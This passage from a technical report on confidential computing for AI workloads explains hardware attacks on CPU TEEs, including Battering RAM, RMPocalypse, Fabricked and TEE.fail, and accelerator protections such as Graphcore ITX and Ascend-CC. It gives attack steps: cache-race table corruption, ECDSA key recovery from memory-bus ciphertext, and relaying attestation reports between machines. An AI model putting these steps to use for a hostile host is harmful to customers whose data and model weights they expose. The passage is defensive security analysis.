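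cysecstream (2026), a blog that reposted the researchers' conference abstract, gives the cost of the board as $50. Intel acknowledges that it gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory under SGX. The Hacker News (2025) lists SEV-SNP as affected too, and says the attack works on all systems with DDR4 memory. Among AMD's servers, that includes the EPYC 7003 series, while the 9004 and 9005 series use DDR5. (TEE.fail, a separate attack, taps DDR5.)

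The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix this. Intel pointed to a feature of some Xeon processors that encrypts memory with several keys. That should help prevent an attacker from reading another VM's data, because data encrypted with one VM's key decrypts to noise under another's. It wouldn't stop an attacker from restoring old ciphertext to its original location, since the right key would still decrypt it.

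De Meulemeester and Wilke see two more thorough remedies. One is stronger cryptography, which could detect replayed memory, but they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, as NVIDIA does on the H100, but this limits the memory's size and makes it inflexible.

### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD responded to Battering RAM by saying that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD took the same position on a different flaw, but released fixes for it as an extra layer of defence.

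The vendors' position has some merit, because someone has to install an interposer by hand in each server, which takes time and leaves evidence, whereas a software flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. A provider can make the attack quite hard by guarding its data halls and never letting a technician work alone.

But the customer then depends on the provider's guards, and the provider is the party that confidential computing was supposed to remove from the trusted computing base. The Record lists corrupt cloud employees and police with access to the hardware among the people who might tamper with a module. Memory encryption is also meant to protect against some physical attacks. The Battering RAM abstract mentions bus snooping and cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads data left in memory chips after the power goes off. Encryption protects against reading the memory bus but not against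 changing the addresses on it, a distinction a customer could easily miss. Anyone renting a confidential server is therefore also trusting the provider's physical security.

### RMPocalypse: a gap while AMD fills in the table

RMPocalypse requires only control of the hypervisor, so it is within AMD's threat model. It exploits the period when the security processor writes the initial ownership table.

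AMD's firmware is supposed to put up two barriers during this period. One stops the processor cores from issuing writes to the table, and the other makes the memory controller discard any that arrive. Schlüter and Shinde found that only the memory controller's barrier was working. Between the cores and the controller are caches, which hold recent writes for a while before passing them on, and this leaves a gap:

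1. The hypervisor asks the security processor to initialise SEV-SNP, which takes about 234 milliseconds.
2. During that time, a core writes a false table entry. The write stays in the cache, where the memory controller's barrier has no effect.
3. The security processor finishes the correct table, removes the barrier and turns on the ownership checks.
4. The cache passes the false entry on to memory, where it replaces the correct one. The ownership checks apply when a core issues a write, and the core issued this one before they started.

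The researchers reached this explanation by elimination. They first suspected that the security processor's writes were bypassing the caches, but a test on an older chip suggested otherwise. When they made the core write straight to memory, the false entry did not survive, so the memory controller's barrier had to be working. Clearing the core's stored access permissions made no difference. The remaining explanation was a missing barrier at the cores, which they couldn't confirm directly because part of the security processor's software is closed.

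An attacker can take over the whole table by falsifying one entry. Each page of the table holds 256 entries, and one entry in the table protects the page that contains it. If the attacker sets that entry to mark the page as the hypervisor's, the hypervisor can rewrite all 256 entries on it. This lets it make neighbouring pages of the table writable, and it can repeat the process until the whole table is writable.

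Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors, and used it on a Zen 5 machine in four ways:

- **Turning on debug mode.** In this mode the hypervisor can ask the security processor to decrypt the VM's memory. The setting is in an encrypted page that has no integrity check, so scrambling the right part of it flips the setting half the time. Ten tries succeed with 99.9% probability and take at most 7.2 milliseconds. The VM has already checked its attestation report by then, so it doesn't notice.
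- **Forging attestation.** The same page holds the hash of the VM's starting software. The researchers replaced a malicious VM's hash with one saved from an honest VM, and the security processor signed it.
- **Rolling back the VM.** They restored an old copy of the VM's processor registers, and a counter in the VM went backwards.
- **Injecting code.** They sent data to the VM in a network packet and moved it over part of the VM's kernel. The final page swaps took about 5 milliseconds.

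They also considered pointing a VM's private page at a PCIe device's registers. The memory controller doesn't encrypt data on its way to a device, so the plaintext would have gone to an address the hypervisor can read. The attack failed because the hardware raised an exception whenever the VM touched such a page.

AMD calls the flaw a race condition and scores it 5.9, according to The Hacker News (2025). That score sounds moderate for a complete break. *RMPocalypse*, the researchers' website, reports that the false write always succeeds. As with the link-encryption flaws, the attacker needs administrator privileges, which a hostile host already has.

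The paper proposes either a working barrier at the cores or a cache flush before the memory barrier is removed. The flush would be simpler, but the researchers suspect that the security processor can't trigger one by itself. *CVE-2025-0033*, a tracker page for the Linux distribution Debian, lists a fixed AMD microcode package in the development releases but marks the packages in two stable releases as vulnerable. A server may get its fix through a BIOS update instead, so the page doesn't show how many cloud machines remain exposed.

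### Fabricked: firmware that misroutes the security processor

The most recent attack begins even earlier and exploits setup work that PCIe requires. AMD's server chips consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The network has separate routing rules for memory and for device addresses. The security processor sets the memory rules before any ordinary core starts. The device rules depend on which PCIe cards are present and how much address space they need, so AMD leaves them to the motherboard's firmware, UEFI, which its threat model treats as untrusted.

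*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes two faults that together break SEV-SNP. When UEFI finishes, it is supposed to signal the security processor to lock the routing rules. The researchers installed a modified UEFI that never sent the signal, and the security processor didn't check. They also found that the network compares the security processor's memory requests with the device rules first, and uses the memory rules only if no device rule matches.

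A hostile host can therefore add a device rule that covers the ownership table's addresses. When the security processor writes the table, the network sends the writes to a device address where nothing responds, and they are lost. Initialisation still reports success, but the table in memory contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. The fixes proposed for RMPocalypse wouldn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't require any core to write during initialisation.

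In 1,006 trials on a Zen 5 server, the researchers turned on a VM's debug mode in an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. Their attestation forgery worked every time. They had no suitable motherboard for testing Zen 3 or Zen 4.

Two of their smaller experiments involved PCIe devices. They changed the route to a USB controller's BAR region without changing the BAR itself, and a read that should have returned the controller's data returned all ones. An accelerator that locks its own BAR under TDISP wouldn't detect this kind of rerouting, though link encryption should limit the damage to lost requests. Nobody has published a test of this attack on such an accelerator.

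In the other experiment, they hid the ownership table from the IOMMU, which checks it before letting a device access memory. The IOMMU read all ones, treated them as a refusal and blocked the network card. That path failed safely, although it made the card unavailable.

To prevent the attack, the researchers recommend that the security processor verify the lock or set it itself, then rebuild its memory map in case UEFI has already created an overlap. AMD told them that a fix was possible and planned to assign CVE-2025-54510. If the wrong routing order is a hardware fault, correcting it might take a new generation of chips, but a reliable lock would block the attack on existing ones.

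Some motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This gives cloud customers little assurance, because large providers often design their own boards and could sign any firmware.

Intel also treats UEFI as untrusted, but uses its own signed modules and microcode to check the configuration. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test that design because it is closed and undocumented. An earlier Google review found no such weakness in TDX. For Arm's CCA, the published documents suggest that the whole boot sequence will be signed, but the researchers had no hardware to test.

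### DMA protection that was only reported

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) describes motherboards whose UEFI firmware reported that DMA protection was active but had not properly enabled the IOMMU. Until the operating system loaded its own defences, a malicious PCIe card could read or change system memory.

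An attacker has to install a card in the machine. The notice describes what such a card could do but gives no measurements. It lists boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI as affected, and GIGABYTE rates the severity at 6.8. Intel, AMD and the server maker Supermicro are among six companies listed as unaffected. Another 14, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Dell, are listed as "unknown". The remedy is a firmware update, and ASUS also tells users to set DMA protection to its full level in the BIOS menu. An owner who installs the update but misses that setting might still be exposed.

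The affected products are mostly desktop and workstation boards, so this case mainly illustrates the boot problem. It also reverses the threat, because the card attacks the host. An accelerator with malicious firmware could do this. The damage to a confidential VM should be limited, since the worst outcome is a hostile host and the VM's design already assumes one, but an ordinary workstation has no such protection.

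### How a false table exposes the accelerator's work

None of these researchers attacked a server while an accelerator was running a confidential job, so the consequences for accelerators are inferred, though four of the cases involve processors that can host such an accelerator.

| Case | Access the attacker needs | Bearing on a server with accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | The memory module once, or software access if its SPD chip is unlocked | AMD hosts that lack the new alias check |
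| Battering RAM | A board fitted to DDR4 memory | Older AMD hosts; many current GPU servers use DDR5 |
| RMPocalypse | The hypervisor | Unpatched AMD hosts, Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| Fabricked | The hypervisor and UEFI | Unpatched AMD hosts; confirmed only on Zen 5 |
| Motherboard IOMMU flaw | A PCIe card fitted by hand | Illustration only, apart from some workstations |

Suppose a customer rents an H100 on an AMD server whose host corrupted the ownership table at boot. The customer's VM starts, checks the GPU's attestation report and finds no problem, because the GPU's firmware is genuine and its firewall is closed to the host. The VM then agrees on session keys with the GPU and begins to load the model.

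The hypervisor then turns on the VM's debug mode and has the security processor decrypt the VM's memory. This exposes the prompts, any weights the VM has not yet encrypted for transfer, and the 44 keys that Gu and colleagues counted. With those keys, the hypervisor can break confidentiality by decrypting its recordings of the bounce buffers. It can also break integrity by encrypting false commands or data for the GPU, which cannot distinguish them from the customer's own if the hypervisor keeps the message counters synchronized.

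The forged attestation is in some ways worse, because the customer could connect to a VM that had a back door from the start. That VM could run a genuine check on the GPU, report that everything was fine and still pass each prompt to the host.

Trusted device assignment wouldn't fix this, because it relies on the VM to reject bad settings, and the host now controls the VM. The IOMMU checks the same table, so the host could also mark the VM's pages as host-owned and give another device access to them.

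The customer's main defence is to insist on up-to-date CPU firmware. The host's owner has to install it, usually as a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer, as AMD (2026) notes in a bulletin on further EPYC flaws. AMD's attestation reports state the firmware version, and AMD ties the signing key to that version, so a customer can refuse old firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on this check that uses only software to extract the secret from which those keys are derived on Zen 3 servers.

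## TEE.fail: when the host CPU's attestation keys are stolen

A customer who refuses old CPU firmware relies on the attestation report for the true version, so the key that signs the report must stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such a key from an Intel server with fully updated firmware. With that key, they could produce a valid report for a confidential VM that did not exist and pair it with a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.

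### Why repeated ciphertext leaks

Like Battering RAM, TEE.fail uses an interposer on the memory bus. Battering RAM redirects addresses, whereas TEE.fail only records the encrypted data that passes.

Intel and AMD encrypt the memory of confidential VMs with AES-XTS, a mode in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. This makes the encryption deterministic. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. Suppose a program writes a series of yes-or-no answers to address 0x4000, and the rest of that 16-byte block never changes. If an observer sees ciphertext beginning 9C, then 41, then 9C again, the first and third answers are the same and the second is different. An observer who also knows that the program always starts with "no" can read all three answers without the key.

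Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes this method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of random data has 2^128 possible values, far too many for a dictionary, and most model weights would be safe from this method for the same reason. Signing keys are more exposed because the software that uses them repeatedly picks entries from a small table.

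Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme. For each signature, the software picks a one-time secret number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching a precomputed value from the table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 lookups. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that they build a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and match each lookup to an entry, which reveals that part of *k*. If *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* the private key and *n* a public constant, the signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

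*s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k* mod *n*.

Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

A single signing operation was enough to leak the Intel key.

Constant-time code does not prevent the leak. It keeps an attacker who measures timing from learning which table entry was chosen, but the chosen value is still written to memory, where the interposer records its ciphertext. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, does not prevent the leak either. It stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's ciphertext, but an interposer reads the bus directly.

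Chuang and colleagues call deterministic encryption a step back from the first version of SGX for PCs, and attribute it to the aim of raising the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The processor could make every write look different by including a counter in the encryption, but it would have to store the counters and protect them from tampering. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes would take up 128 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory.

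### Equipment, processors and keys

The interposer cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, and Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could build one. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a server's owner has both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

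The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's response also covers the fourth generation and Xeon 6.

| Key recovered | Where it was in use | What the attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Provisioning Certification Key | An SGX enclave on an updated Intel server | Sign false SGX and TDX reports |
| An ECDSA key used by OpenSSL | A confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server | Sign messages as the software in that VM |
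| A node's private key for Secret, a blockchain | An SGX enclave | Obtain the master key that all of Secret's validators share |

The table does not include AMD's attestation key, which AMD keeps in its security processor, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026). Intel's Provisioning Certification Key was in an SGX enclave whose memory traffic Chuang and colleagues could record. The AMD result therefore threatens secrets inside the VM, but it does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD reports. Those secrets include the VM's half of the key exchange with its GPU. A similar attack on the key exchange calculation seems plausible, though Chuang and colleagues do not describe one.

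The Secret result also matters for AI companies. If a model owner gives every server the same key for decrypting the weights, an attacker who breaks into one server can decrypt every copy.

### Two valid reports from two machines

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Intel server produces its signed attestation report, called a quote. The VM obtains a report from the TDX module and passes it to a separate enclave, which signs it with an attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the PCK. Someone who steals the PCK can create a new attestation key, certify it and sign any report with it. The TEE.fail researchers forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and according to the Ritual employee's review, it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

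The GPU's report relies on a separate chain of keys from the CPU's. It shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running approved firmware in confidential mode, but not which computer the chip is in. The VM normally links the GPU to a computer when it authenticates the GPU, and the CPU's quote shows that the VM is running software that does this. In NVIDIA's published sequence, the GPU does not check the CPU's quote.

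An attacker with a stolen Intel key could exploit this arrangement as follows:

1. The attacker runs the customer's software on server A, an ordinary machine with no TEE protection. Server B, somewhere else, has a GPU in confidential mode.
2. The customer's verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The attacker forwards the number to server B. Its GPU signs a genuine report that includes the number.
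4. The attacker writes a false TDX quote with the measurements the customer expects, the same random number and a public key whose private half the attacker holds. The attacker signs the quote with the stolen key's authority.
5. The verifier checks both reports. The signatures are valid, the firmware is current, the measurements match and the random number is correct.
6. The verifier concludes that the reports describe one protected machine, encrypts the model's decryption key to the public key in the quote and sends it. The attacker decrypts the weights on server A.

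The random number does not help because it proves only that the reports are recent, and both of them are.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of substitution with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting one from a different computer as their own, while running a notebook tool and a language-model interface with no TEE protection.

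The H100's firewall still works in this scenario, but it protects a GPU that does not hold the customer's data. The attack breaks both confidentiality and integrity. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers: "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output". The host can also see activity patterns, because a GPU outside confidential mode exposes its performance counters to the host. Availability is no worse, because the operator could already stop the job.

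### Vendor responses

Intel and AMD responded on 28 October 2025, the day of the disclosure. Intel said the work did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans for mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports these two advisories and mentions none from NVIDIA, whose threat model already excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

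### Binding the reports together

A more careful verifier could require each report to identify the other device. The VM would put a hash of the GPU's identity and session key into the CPU quote, which has a field for data the VM chooses. The GPU would include the VM's public key in its own signed report. The verifier could then reject a GPU report that an attacker relayed from an unrelated VM's session.

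This binding helps when the CPU's attestation key is still secret. An attacker who has stolen the key can put any hash in a forged quote, which defeats the first half of the binding. The second half forces the attacker to open a real session with a confidential GPU, but a fake VM can do that by running NVIDIA's driver. The GPU would then encrypt its traffic with session keys the attacker holds. Binding therefore makes the relay harder but doesn't restore trust in the CPU.

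Vendors have begun to combine the two checks. Intel described the original problem as two independent TEEs that needed attestation from two different services. Intel (2026) now offers a single workflow for TDX and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. This is more convenient, but checking both reports in one request does not by itself prove that they come from the same machine.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), still a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026, goes further by requiring cryptographic links between the CPU, the VM and the GPUs to prevent substitution. It covers TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure.

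### Proving where the server is

An attestation report certifies a processor's model, microcode and starting software. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, points out that the report gives no evidence of the processor's location. A server in a basement can produce the same report as one in a guarded data centre.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers confirm the server is in a secure location, or accept only a list of known CPUs. The quote identifies the platform whose key signed it, so a verifier with such a list would reject a key stolen from a hobbyist's server but accept one stolen from a listed server.

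Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a format for this evidence: a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The three work for Intel, and the draft dates from July 2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel had not yet released the tools for it and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. The review also compares what cloud companies offered in 2026:

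| Provider | Signed evidence that the machine is the provider's own |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through certificates for a virtual security chip in each VM |
| Google Cloud | Not for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs; yes for containers in its Confidential Space service |
| Amazon Nitro | Yes, but Nitro enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor and have no hardware memory encryption |
| OVH and OpenMetal | No |

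Google's entry may be out of date, because the review says work on such evidence might be finished by mid-2026. Rezabek (2026) also notes that Google already signs certificates for its VMs' virtual security chips, which he considers a partial signal of where a VM is running. The TDX quote does not include that signature.

A separate industry project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. It plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring but has deployed neither, and visiting every CPU would be hard to scale. All of these methods assume the owner of the building is honest. Rezabek's design explicitly trusts the provider to maintain physical integrity and issue correct certificates.

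### Changing the memory or revoking the key

Encrypting every write with a new counter value would stop the leak. Integrity checks alone would not, because TEE.fail reads memory traffic without changing it, but they would detect altered data. The processor also needs to check that data is current to catch an attacker who restores old data along with its valid check value. A customer would still have to trust the processor's internal circuits and the secrets stored in them.

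Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, so existing processors cannot get this protection through an update. Neither company announced a new engine in its response. Programmers could rewrite sensitive code so that repeated values look different in memory, but The Hacker News reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* recommends keeping critical keys in on-chip memory. That would protect an attestation key, but the chip doesn't have room for everything a VM handles.

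Intel can already revoke a server's certificate if it learns that someone has stolen the server's key. But someone has to discover the theft first, and recording a memory bus leaves no trace in the attestation report. Verifiers also have to check for revocation, and zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, from mid-2025, found that a library for checking quotes did not. Phala may have fixed this since. The check would not have stopped the TEE.fail demonstration, because Intel had not revoked the key.

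The owner of a server can also reset its SGX identity, after which old ownership statements no longer apply. This lets an honest owner recover from a theft, but a dishonest owner could sign a statement for the new identity and steal the new key.

### How much this matters for GPU customers

There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory when the researchers published it. A remote attacker who controls only software cannot carry out the attack. A customer whose VM runs on an untouched server still gets the protection NVIDIA describes. Physical security at a large cloud company is as much of an obstacle to TEE.fail as it is to Battering RAM.

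The Ritual employee's review identifies less conspicuous ways for a malicious insider to attack. The host gives each VM a set of ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and can include small programs that the VM's kernel runs. Such a program can read and write the VM's private memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values that customers could use to check the tables. An interposer may not be the easiest attack for an operator of Google's size.

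An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key in private and use the key to impersonate confidential VMs elsewhere, without physical access to the customer's provider. A customer who accepts any valid quote has no protection against this. Also checking who owns the machine prevents the attack, unless the key came from an approved machine.

The risk is greatest when a company sends its model to servers that someone else owns. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is part of a design for running proprietary models this way. In that design, a key service releases the model's key after attestation. The appendix's tests require the service to refuse a modified VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired reference data. A forged quote would show none of these faults. The server's operator has unlimited physical access and is the party the model owner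 wants to exclude, so proof that the server is in the operator's building does little to protect the model.

Running the same job with several operators can help with integrity, because one honest operator's results may expose a false answer, but it weakens confidentiality, because each additional operator holds another copy of the weights. A model owner who distrusts the operator would do better with an accelerator that needs no CPU TEE, because a stolen CPU key could not be used to impersonate that accelerator.

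## Graphcore ITX and Ascend-CC: accelerators that do not trust the host CPU

On an H100 server, a confidential VM protected by the CPU's TEE checks the GPU's attestation report, agrees on keys with the GPU and encrypts the data. If the server has no CPU TEE, the customer's own computer has to do these jobs remotely, and the accelerator has to protect itself against all the software on the host. The host still enumerates the accelerator, assigns its BARs and carries its traffic.

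Nine of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed work with any CPU, even one without a TEE. Two of the nine, ITX and GuardAIn, run on commercial AI chips. ITX (IPU Trusted Extensions) is an experimental feature of a Graphcore chip. GuardAIn, originally called Ascend-CC, is modified firmware for a Huawei NPU.

### A security chip on the Graphcore board

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers from Microsoft, Graphcore and other companies built ITX into the GC200, a model of Graphcore's accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The chip has 1,472 small cores, called tiles, which together hold about 900 MB of memory. Every access to that memory takes a fixed time, so the compiler can plan each calculation and data transfer before a job starts.

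The root of trust is a microcontroller on the accelerator board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When it first powers up, it generates a random secret and stores it where only its first-stage boot code can read it. The manufacturer never has a copy. At each later boot, the CCU combines the secret with a hash of its next piece of firmware to derive new keys, so altered firmware can normally be detected because its keys are different. The second boot stage is an exception because it also receives the card's permanent key, which a malicious version could use to falsely certify that other firmware is running. The CCU therefore runs a second stage only if the manufacturer has signed it.

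To start a protected job, the CCU waits for pending transfers to finish, switches the IPU to trusted mode, wipes the tiles' memory and records the configuration registers. From then on, the host cannot use the BARs to reach those registers or the memory. Only the CCU and a second microcontroller that manages the board have access. The IPU leaves trusted mode only through a reset, which wipes the keys and the memory. After a hard reset, the board's microcontroller wipes the memory before it turns the host link back on.

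The CCU then signs a report covering the registers, the job description and the certificates of all participants. For example, a company might supply the model and two hospitals the training data. Each checks the report and sends its decryption key to the CCU in encrypted form. All three can then disconnect while the host works through the job without being able to read its contents.

### Encrypted frames and a fixed schedule

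Four encryption engines sit between the IPU's PCIe block and its tiles. Two work in each direction, at 16 GB per second each, which is enough to keep up with a PCIe 4.0 link. All the ITX hardware together takes up less than 1% of the chip's area.

Data travels in frames of up to 1 KB. A full frame has a 16-byte initialisation vector, 992 bytes of ciphertext and a 16-byte authentication tag, so about 3% of the traffic is overhead. The tag shows that nobody has altered the frame but not where the frame belongs, so a host could send frame 3 in place of frame 2 and the engine would accept it.

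To prevent this, the compiler builds each initialisation vector from the stream's identity and the frame's number. The program on the tile compares the number of each arriving frame with the number expected next. If they differ, the tile raises a security exception and the CCU can end the job. This comparison also detects replayed and missing frames.

The compiler also fixes the schedule. It runs on a computer that the model's developer trusts, and turns the whole training job into a program for every tile, including when each tile reads or writes data. The developer encrypts these programs before uploading them. A separate job description lists the decryption keys that the CCU must load at each stage. The host still requests each key change, but if it requests the wrong key, decryption fails and the job stops. Vaswani and colleagues note that on a GPU, by contrast, the driver and runtime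 control execution throughout, so customers have to trust them for integrity.

The prototype never checks the job description's hash of the program, which is meant to catch a host that replaces the encrypted program together with its key. It also can't securely resume a job from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Even the full design does not guarantee that a resumed job starts from the newest checkpoint. The CCU's report includes the checkpoint's number, but participants would have to keep their own record of these numbers to notice that the host had gone back to an old checkpoint.

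### Where 5% and 17 times come from

Vaswani and colleagues report that ITX adds less than 5% overhead and runs up to 17 times faster than a CPU protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. They compared one IPU on an early development board, with its clock reduced to 900 MHz, to a 48-core confidential VM on an AMD EPYC 7763. Both trained three sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of 50,000 small images. The table gives the speeds in images per second.

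| Network | CPU with SEV-SNP | IPU without protection | IPU with ITX | Extra time from ITX | ITX speed relative to SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1,276 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% | 13.6 times |
| ResNet-56 | 446 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% | 17.3 times |
| ResNet-110 | 212 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% | 13.4 times |

The two headline figures come from different networks. ResNet-56 gave the 17-fold speed-up, with an overhead of 14%, and only ResNet-110 stayed below 5%.

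The overheads vary widely because nearly all the extra time is fixed, so a job that runs for weeks would hardly be affected. At the speeds in the table, ITX added about 34 seconds to both training runs, raising the time for ResNet-20 from about 58 seconds to 92 and for ResNet-110 from 1,089 to 1,123. Vaswani and colleagues attribute 96% of the overhead to setting up and closing the protected session, and 4% to encryption during training.

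The speed-up over SEV-SNP comes mostly from using an AI chip instead of a CPU, since the IPU was already 12 to 20 times faster without any protection. Vaswani and colleagues did not compare ITX with a confidential GPU, and the networks they tested are tiny compared with a modern language model.

The ITX paper acknowledges two physical weaknesses in the prototype. The CCU is a separate chip, so someone with access to the board could tap the wires and copy the keys on their way to the IPU. The links between IPUs also carry plaintext, which would matter for any model too large for one chip. Moving the CCU onto the IPU and encrypting those links would fix both problems, but would require a new generation of chips.

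### Ascend-CC: taking memory back from the host

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) criticises ITX for needing new hardware and a special compiler, and for ruling out interactive work. The team, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, changed only the firmware and supporting software of an existing NPU, the Ascend 910A. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference, describes the design under a new name, with fuller memory rules and tests of training.

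The 910A has 32 cores for neural-network calculations, four general-purpose Arm cores, a control processor that runs the firmware, and a scheduler that assigns tasks. It has 32 GB of memory. Normally the host decides where in that memory to put the weights, inputs and results. In what Dhar and colleagues call delegation, Ascend-CC leaves this job to the host but removes the host's access to the memory before any plaintext appears there.

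The 910A has its own IOMMU, which checks accesses that arrive over PCIe. Unlike the host's IOMMU, it limits what the host can reach in the NPU's memory, and only the NPU's control processor can change it. The sequence is:

1. The host reserves space on the NPU and copies in the encrypted model and input.
2. The host gives the command to run the model.
3. The control processor deletes the host's mappings to the model, the input and the working space, and confirms this to the scheduler.
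4. The scheduler has the Arm cores check the tasks and decrypt the data in place.

If step 4 came before step 3, the host could read the plaintext in between. Before returning memory to the host, the firmware must encrypt the contents or overwrite them with zeros.

The firmware enforces these rules, so they hold only if it can be trusted. Huawei burns a secret key into each chip during manufacture. At boot, the control processor checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and measures the firmware. The NPU sends a signed copy of that measurement to the model's owner and the user when it agrees on keys with each of them, so they can refuse old firmware. The firmware also blocks commands for inspecting memory and profiling jobs.

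### One inference request

When a user sends a private input to a model on this NPU, the model's owner and the user each share a different key with the NPU. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the checks with a very small model that has three tasks, each running its own program: copy the input in, multiply two matrices, and copy the result out.

The checks use message authentication codes (MACs), short values that only someone with the right key can compute. The model's owner computes one for each program, *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, and then a sequence code that covers all three in order:

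*s* = MAC(model key, *m*₁ ‖ *m*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

The sign ‖ means that one value follows another. The owner gives *s* to the user. The request then proceeds like this:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and input to the NPU. It places the three programs at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30, and queues three tasks that point to them. If it has changed any of the encrypted data, the NPU will detect this when it checks the tags.
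2. The host sends the list of addresses to the user. The user's computer returns one MAC for the list and another for *s*, both computed with the user's key.
3. The host orders the NPU to run the model, and the firmware removes the host's access to the memory and the task queue. The host could send an interrupt at this moment to disrupt the lock. That would stall the job but expose nothing, because the scheduler does not start decryption without confirmation that the lock is in place.
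4. The scheduler compares the queued tasks with the list that the user approved. If the host has since added a task or changed a program's address, the NPU detects the difference and aborts.
5. An Arm core decrypts the programs in the listed order and recomputes the sequence code. Suppose the host had listed 0x10, 0x30 and 0x20. The user would have approved this list, having no way to know what was at each address, and step 4 would have passed. But the sequence code now comes out wrong, so the NPU stops before it decrypts the weights. Leaving out the multiplication would have the same effect.
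6. The NPU decrypts the weights and the input, runs the tasks and encrypts the result with the user's key.
7. The firmware gives the host access to the encrypted result and wipes the input. The weights stay decrypted and locked, ready for the next request.

| What the host tries | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Altering the model or the input | Detected by the authentication tags |
| Adding, reordering or omitting a task | Detected before the NPU decrypts the weights |
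| Remapping a buffer during the job | Prevented, because only the scheduler can have mappings changed |
| Placing the result buffer on top of the weights | Prevented, because the firmware rejects overlapping memory |
| Replaying an old input or result | Apparently tolerated |
| Resetting the chip | Tolerated, and the job is lost |

Neither Ascend paper describes a counter or another way to recognise an old message. An input from earlier in the same session would still have a valid tag, so the NPU would process it again. The host couldn't read the answer, but it could deliver that answer, or one it had saved, in response to a new question. This weakens integrity, although new keys for each session limit the host to replaying messages from the current one. Numbering the messages would prevent this, as it does in ITX and on the H100.

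It is harder to judge whether a reset could expose the decrypted weights. The firmware must wipe or encrypt memory before returning it to the host, but the papers don't explain how the chip enforces this across a reset, although Vaswani and colleagues do explain it for ITX.

### Composition attacks

Checking each operation separately is not enough to protect a model, because the host can mount a composition attack, in which it puts individually authorised operations in an order that exposes data.

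Suppose an NPU can copy memory, encrypt a result for the user and release that result to the host, all of which ordinary work requires. A host could add a task that copies 4 KB of weights into the result buffer. The NPU would encrypt those weights with the user's key and release them. Even if the encryption worked correctly, a user working with the host could then decrypt the weights. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so copying it all would take roughly four million requests.

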